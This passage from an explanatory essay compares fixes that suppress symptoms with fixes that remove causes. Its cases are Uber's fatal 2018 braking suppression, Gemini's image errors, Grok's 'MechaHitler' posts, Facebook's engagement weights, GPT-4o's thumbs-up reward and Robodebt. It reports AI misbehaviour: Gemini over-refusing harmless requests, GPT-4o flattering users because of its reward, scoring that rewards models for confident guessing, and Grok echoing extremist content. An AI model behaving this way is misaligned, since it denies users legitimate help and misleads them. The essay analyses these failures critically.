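Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving software on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, in modified Volvos. One employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's records.

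Uber was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so it added what it called action suppression. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software withheld that braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the employee could take control. The software did not alert the employee when this second began.

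If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber hadn't designed the car to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
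| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second suppression began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ended; alert sounded, gradual slowing planned |
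| 0.02 | | The employee took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its employees to expect this. Software that misclassifies objects and predicts their paths wrongly will brake for harmless objects and also miss real hazards. Suppression reduced the needless braking but didn't correct these errors, and it delayed the response to real hazards.

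The one-second delay wasn't decisive by itself. When it began, the car was already too close to stop within its braking limits, so without the delay the software would still only have sounded the alert and slowed gradually. If the car had instead started braking at that moment as hard as it was allowed to, a simple calculation from the recorded speeds suggests it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the software could increase the braking only slowly. With the looser limit on abrupt braking that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. Both figures assume that the brakes respond instantly and that she stays in the car's path.

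The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with the rule against braking to make a crash less severe, and had too little backup for either. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one of two competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

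That left the employee as the main safeguard. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

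False alarms were a legitimate worry. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The report doesn't give the number that followed needless braking, but sudden stops carry their own risk.

After the crash, Uber changed its detection software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing anywhere. With better detection, the car no longer needed the delay, so Uber shortened it in steps while watching for side effects, then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

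### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Image generators tend to repeat the skew of the pictures they learn from. For example, DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, describes a request for images of lawyers that produces only men. Google tried to avoid this when it let its chatbot Gemini create pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Google had paused the feature by February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

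Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's diagnosis the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive.

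The historical images came from an attempt to prevent stereotypes, while the refusals were a separate overcorrection caused by excessive caution. If a team had treated them as one problem and removed the tuning for variety, the model might have gone back to showing only male lawyers and still refused ordinary requests.

Critics disagreed about Google's motives. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming". Others saw a clumsy but sincere attempt at variety, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group. The images don't show who was right, because a deliberate policy and a badly limited rule could produce the same images. Records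 of which requests Google tested before release would be better evidence.

DiResta's complaint holds whatever the motives were, because something between the request and the picture replaced what the user asked for with what the company apparently thought the user should have. This is a particular risk of adjusting outputs instead of changing how the model is trained, because the adjustment applies to every request unless somebody specifies exceptions.

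Google would have found the error with a short test of three kinds of requests: those that don't specify a person's race, such as "someone walking a dog"; those that do, such as Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog"; and those with a historical setting. The tuning should have changed only the responses to the first kind.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. In mid-2025, Musk and some supporters complained that it leaned to the left. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) describes one answer that annoyed Musk. Grok had said that since 2016, right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this "parroting legacy media" and promised a change. According to NPR, the answer was true. If so, at least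 part of what xAI treated as a failure was a correct answer.

On the weekend of July 5 and 6, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness and stopped Grok's public replies that day.

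xAI published its diagnosis at the end of the week, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. According to xAI, late on July 7 an update to the software around the model accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. The company used ablations to find the harmful lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines together made Grok echo extremist posts in the same thread. The company deleted the old code and reorganised the system.

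Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is plausible as a partial explanation, but critics disputed it. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The American Prospect (2025) reports a view among experts that Musk was almost certainly retraining Grok, rewriting its prompt or both, to move it to the right. On the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) had already described users' complaints about a rightward shift and linked them to the new system prompt.

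An accident and a deliberate policy could both have contributed. xAI intentionally added an instruction to be politically incorrect, then accidentally restored a similar one about two days later. Its account explains the 16 hours, but not why the company had written such instructions.

xAI had said the faulty update was independent of the language model, but Musk blamed the model itself. In a July 12 post quoted by Maginative, Musk reported spending several hours on the system prompt but finding "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first learn from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these two causes, because the posts required both hateful training material and instructions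 that brought it out. Removing the instructions stops the posts, but another instruction or a determined user could still elicit them.

The correction to Grok, a line meant to change one kind of answer, shifted many others, some of them in the opposite direction from what Musk wanted. The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok questions from an ideology survey. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary of the results, by July 11 more than half of its answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The Decoder adds that Grok had reversed its answer about political violence and now associated the left with more incidents. Later changes brought it closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

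More patches followed within days. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of two faults in Grok 4, the next version. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes about itself. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. Grok's searches could now return material about the first failure, so deleting the instructions behind that failure could no longer undo all of its effects.

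### Signs that separate suppression from repair

The table lists checks a team can make after a fix.

| Check | Result if the fix only suppresses | Result if it removes the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the filter or instruction in a private test | The failure returns | The failure stays rare |
| Try tasks and products that share the suspected cause | The failure appears there | It becomes rarer there too |
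| Use a measure that played no part in the fix | Little change | Improvement |
| Count good outputs that have disappeared | Often many | Few |
| Count the opposite error | Often more | No more than before |
| Watch the list of exceptions | It grows | It shrinks |

The most direct check is to switch off the filter, which usually only the company can do. Google could have run Photos without the block on a large, varied set of portraits and published the error rate. Outsiders have to rely on other checks, such as the new measure Gonen and Goldberg used or WIRED's count of the animals missing from Photos' search results.

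One bad sign doesn't prove that a fix only treats the symptom. A company may repair a fault and keep a filter as an extra precaution, as Google perhaps did. A real repair may also eliminate some good outputs. Developers need to measure the opposite error separately from the start, because nobody is complaining about it yet. For example, when Amsterdam corrected a welfare model for bias against some groups, bias against others appeared.

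### When suppression is the right choice

Margaret Mitchell, who helped found Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that few people need to search for gorillas, while a racist label does serious harm even if extremely rare.

Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018, according to WIRED. If each had 1,000 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still have produced 500 offensive labels. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion, Google would have needed to test about 3 billion pictures without a single error. A narrower filter that blocked primate labels only on pictures containing a person would not have been easy either, because the system had failed in the first place by not recognising some people as people.

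This justifies acting at once and keeping the block while the cause remains. It is a weaker argument for keeping the block for eight years without published results, particularly as Mitchell supported a temporary measure. Google could have decided in advance what error rate would allow it to lift the block.

When a failure first appears, a fast fix often matters more than a precise one. Google's pause on generating any images of people was blunt, but it stopped both of Gemini's errors before anyone had distinguished between them. OpenAI likewise changed GPT-4o's instructions overnight, before most of the diagnosis was done.

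The consequences of a wrong suppression matter as much as the urgency. If Google blocks a label unnecessarily, someone can't find a photo from the zoo, but a car that suppresses its brakes unnecessarily may hit a person, so its fallback has to work within that same second. Uber relied on an employee as the fallback, but the software hadn't warned them.

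## Changing what the system is rewarded for: recommenders and chatbots

Developers can change a system's outputs directly, by blocking a label or adding a line to a prompt, or they can change the score that determines which outputs it produces. Changing the score acts closer to the cause, since a feed that ranks posts by clicks will keep promoting clickbait however many bad posts the company removes. But the new score is usually another proxy with its own weaknesses, so the failure may reappear in another form.

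### How a feed ranks posts

Social media companies want people to enjoy the product and keep using it. Neither aim helps software choose the next post for a particular person, because nobody can measure how one post affects a user's satisfaction months later. Companies therefore rely on engagement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines as any score based only on users' moment-to-moment actions. A typical ranking system works in four steps:

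1. It collects the posts it could show, such as those from the user's friends.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

The score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the probability of a reaction and each *w* is the weight given to that reaction. The software learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people choose the weights.

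Suppose a user could see three posts. For each post, the table gives the predicted chance of a like, an emoji reaction and a comment, and its score under two sets of weights for these reactions.

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Local news report | 20% | 4% | 2% | 0.26 | 1.00 |
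| Insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 10% | 6% | 0.21 | 2.35 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first and the insult last. The second set of weights reverses the order, although the predictions about the user are the same. Comments contribute 1.80 of the insult's 2.35 points. The change shifts the advantage from posts that are easy to like to posts that people reply to, and the formula counts replies in a quarrel the same as replies in a friendly conversation.

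The predictions will also soon change, because publishers notice which posts spread and make more like them. This changes which posts are available to rank, as well as their order.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The second set of weights comes from Facebook. In 2017 its users commented, liked and reshared less, and original posts continued a long decline. The company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

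In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He said the change was meant to improve people's well-being, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for them than interacting. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

The new measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article from 2021, gives the points from an internal note:

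| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz instead report that Facebook gave 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" one. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or parts of words. Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger, even an angry one, would still earn 9 points.

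Facebook chose these numbers in just over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more their authors would post. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. This was a serious gap, because people who say they value comments are probably thinking of their friends, not of a BuzzFeed post that drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

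The change worked by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and, in tests that August, mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on the platform, as predicted, but a 2019 note seen by Metz listed time spent looking at the feed among the gains. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

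Other measurements pointed to problems. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019, other Facebook employees reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% because of the new ranking.

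These complaints came from interested parties. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign. But Facebook's internal research was consistent with the complaints. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article on the internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

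Angry reactions had most of their influence on certain kinds of post, so average figures would have hidden their effect. Users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes.

### What Facebook corrected

Facebook already tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their ranking scores, for example by half. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half a billion points was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, so the cut didn't work on the posts that spread most.

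Staff proposed several changes to the formula itself.

| Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lower the weight of all emoji reactions | Cut from 5 to 4 in 2018, and to 1.5 in 2020 |
| Weight angry reactions less than others | Rejected in 2019; set to 0 in September 2020, with "love" and "sad" at 2 |
| Stop boosting posts likely to attract shares and comments down a long chain of reshares | Adopted for civic and health posts in spring 2020; Zuckerberg resisted a wider change |
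| Ignore single-character comments, which had counted as 15 likes | Adopted in 2020 |
| Limit the weight of live video, which could reach 600 likes | Capped at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 |

In the dispute over reshares, Facebook judged a proposed correction to its MSI measure by its effect on MSI, which made the measure harder to correct. Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, wrote after meeting Zuckerberg in April 2020 that he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Any change that removed comments from angry arguments would have lowered MSI and looked like a loss, even if users welcomed it. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

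When Facebook finally gave angry reactions no weight, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations because Facebook changed the formula and measured the result. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the angry emoji, because Facebook planned the change as part of a package that also altered other reactions and removed worthless comments, and the angry reaction's weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5. Metz adds that staff consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

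Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, answered the Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He also argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. Other Facebook representatives told reporters that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. They said the company had tested three strengths of the new formula before launch, and noted that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades.

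Clegg is right that a company can't adopt every proposal from its researchers, and the documents don't show how much MSI affected politics as a whole. But he doesn't address the weights or the findings about anger. In the one case with a published result, the trade-off that executives feared didn't appear. MSI was a displacing fix because it slowed the decline in interaction but gave an advantage to posts that people fought over.

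A later, much broader correction made news in general less visible on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to 21 other pages rose. Reactions to low-quality sources fell the most. When the company reversed course in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources, so the reduction had evidently suppressed the problem only while it lasted.

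### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube replaced its proxy years before Facebook did. Until 2012 it ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it recommended. Misleading and sexualised preview images became common, so YouTube switched to expected watch time.

Suppose 10% of people click on a clickbait video and leave after 20 seconds, 4% click on a five-minute lesson and watch it all, and 1% click on a conspiracy film and watch 40 minutes of it. Ranking by clicks puts the clickbait first. But the average watch time for each person who sees the recommendation is 2 seconds for the clickbait (0.10 × 20), 12 seconds for the lesson and 24 seconds for the film. Ranking by watch time corrects the original fault, because the lesson now beats the clickbait, but it also puts the film first because a few people watch it for a long time.

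TikTok seems to have the opposite bias. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the platform treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, which may be why videos of under 15 seconds still dominated after TikTok allowed longer ones.

YouTube has made further corrections since 2012. It began surveying viewers about their satisfaction, and in January 2019 it said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

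By then many critics believed that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers step by step to extreme political videos. The evidence for this is disputed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) summarises later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. This suggests many of them were looking for such material.

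Those studies don't fully rule out a role for YouTube's recommendations. A viewer may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube recommended it a year earlier, and data collected after the 2019 correction can't show what the system did before it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that blaming either the algorithm or the users is a false choice because each responds to the other, and that researchers are far from being able to observe the whole loop. It now seems doubtful that recommendations generally drew viewers with no prior interest in extremism into it, but they may still have pushed some people further in a direction they had already chosen.

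### What people engage with and what they say they want

An obvious alternative is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested how much difference this would make on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension hid each person's engagement-ranked timeline while it collected the first ten tweets there and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

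| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make a random tweet from the engagement timeline angrier than a random one from the other timeline about 63% of the time. Users slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall but liked its political tweets less, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site.

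The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking users what they want therefore also replaced one problem, provocation, with another, one-sidedness. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

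That last result comes from an exploratory analysis with only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A feed that makes people angrier for a few minutes may not change their opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties. By contrast, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which switching on the "For You" feed appeared to shift opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after people switched back.

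In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in late 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their values. The weight the algorithm gives to replies may therefore be part of the reason for the mismatch in promoted posts.

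Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If every other action counted as one like, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the points (27 × 6.8 = 184, against 93 for everything else). Facebook made much the same mistake when it gave a comment 30 points. Epstein and colleagues stress that they haven't shown replies cause the mismatch, and X may have changed its weights since 2023.

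Epstein acknowledged in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that ranking by stated values could produce an echo chamber. Northwestern (2026) reports a test of another approach, a feed that shows fewer posts from extremely frequent posters and fewer posts likely to be toxic. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

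A company that trains a chatbot also combines several signals into one score, but uses the score to change the model rather than to sort posts. For the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes also reward an answer for agreeing with them.

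OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of a primary reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. This can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and training uses a weighted average of the primary signal and a second one.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Score with 0% thumbs | Score with 20% thumbs | Score with 40% thumbs |
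|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. A test at 20% would show no problem, and a second small change could then reverse the result. OpenAI's update also changed the use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In some cases memory made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

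This helps explain the good A/B test result. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval and then checked whether users approved, so the test could have caught a model that users disliked, but not one they liked because it flattered them. The offline tests didn't depend on user approval, but none of them measured flattery.

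That left the expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers. A company can't hold back every release because of vague unease, but here the unease came from the only check that could have detected the problem.

OpenAI's overnight change to the chatbot's instructions reduced much of the harm, but the chatbot still used a model trained to flatter. The rollback took that model out of use, which completely fixed the problem for users. OpenAI still had to decide how to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the next update.

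The company promised to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, before future releases. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good, and that it might let volunteers try new versions first. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that endorses bad decisions.

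It is hard to correct behavior that many users like, as later events showed. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. A team that had judged the August change only by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have concluded that reducing flattery was the mistake. The complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone followed in November and eventually led OpenAI to the reward behind the goblins. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

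### Scoring that rewards guessing

Test scores can have a similar effect to user ratings. Language models sometimes produce plausible false statements, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding a test for hallucinations, though a natural response, isn't enough as long as most other tests reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains separately how false answers arise and why they persist. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and some facts in it follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model with only this first stage of training will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

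Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and both can answer 700 correctly without guessing. The careful model responds "I don't know" to the other 300. The guessing model answers them all and gets 60 right.

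| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Guessing | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 520 | 40 |

Without a penalty, the model that gives 240 false answers ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". If the guessing model leads by 6 percentage points on each of nine such tests, the careful model must lead by more than 54 points on a tenth test, for hallucination, to have the better average. Adding a hallucination test therefore does little to change which model looks best.

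Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the tests that developers already use. Each question would state a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a level of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. Stating the level lets a model adjust to it, as a student does when an exam announces its penalty for wrong answers.

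One objection is that better scoring can't remove the underlying cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that current tests reward guessing but holds that more basic limits guarantee some false answers. Another cause it identifies is that the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. Changing every public test would not change that preference. Kalai and colleagues reply that false answers are not inevitable, because a program that looked up a fixed list of answers and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. That is correct, but few people would want such a chatbot. In practice, developers have to decide how many useful answers they are willing to lose to avoid a false one.

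The argument also identifies an incentive but includes no measurement of its effect. A public test influences a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between versions. Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward penalises wrong answers, then comparing them on ordinary questions outside the tests.

A model also has to gauge its own uncertainty, and the wording of its answers is currently a poor guide to this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it referred to, models that answered anyway mentioned the gap or stated their assumption only 5.7% of the time. The instructions in these tests didn't specify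 a confidence level, so the models might do better under the proposed scoring. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that GPT-4's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy before its final training, and less closely afterwards, which suggests that the model had some of the necessary information.

Finally, a penalty for wrong answers can make a model too cautious. At a confidence level of 90%, an answer that is 85% likely to be right scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 on average, so the model should withhold it. That is reasonable for the dose of a medicine, but a chatbot that helps people choose a film would withhold many answers that were probably right.

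## Automated decisions: adjusting the model when the rule or target is wrong

A badly chosen score can do more harm when an organisation uses it to decide who must repay a benefit or who gets extra medical care. When such decisions are wrong, the organisation often tries to improve the model or the software around it. This works if the model's predictions are inaccurate, but not if the model is accurately predicting the wrong thing or the organisation is applying a rule that is unlawful or makes no sense.

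### Telling the three faults apart

Suppose the invented online shop uses a model to decide which customers get a refund for faulty goods. If the model often mistakes broken kettles for working ones, its predictions are inaccurate. If the shop trained it to predict which customers will complain when refused, its predictions may be very accurate, but customers with broken kettles who wouldn't complain will get no refund. If the shop refuses all refunds on sale items, including those the law requires, it will break the law even if the model identifies sale items perfectly.

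| Fault | How to test for it | What can cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate predictions | Compare predictions with what happened, in new cases and for each group | Better data or a better model |
| Wrong target | Compare predictions with a separate measure of what the organisation cares about | Training towards a different target |
| Bad rule | Assume every prediction is correct, and ask whether the decision would be lawful and sensible | Changing or dropping the rule |

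Testing the rule first makes sense because it needs no data and may take only a meeting with a lawyer and someone who knows the people affected. A system can also have more than one of these faults, so finding inaccurate predictions doesn't show that the target and the rule are sound.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software used a fixed formula rather than a trained model, and the formula was the main fault.

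*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the scheme replaced an older process. Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, had long compared the income people reported with tax records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They had to try every other way to find the real figures before they could spread a year's income evenly over the period.

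From July 2015 the department stopped asking employers what recipients had earned and left recipients to prove it themselves. If they didn't reply, or left gaps, staff used averaged income. Software took over much of the work in 2016, and the department planned about 783,000 reviews for the 2016–17 financial year, roughly 39 times the previous number.

A simplified example with invented rates shows what averaging does. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and does not claim the benefit. From January to June she has no shifts and correctly receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Her employer reports to the tax office that she worked there all year and earned A$26,000.

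The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and uses the result, A$1,000, as her income for every fortnight. At that income, each of her 13 benefit payments should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 lower. She therefore gets a bill for 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

The table compares her with two people who also received the full benefit from January to June but hid their earnings.

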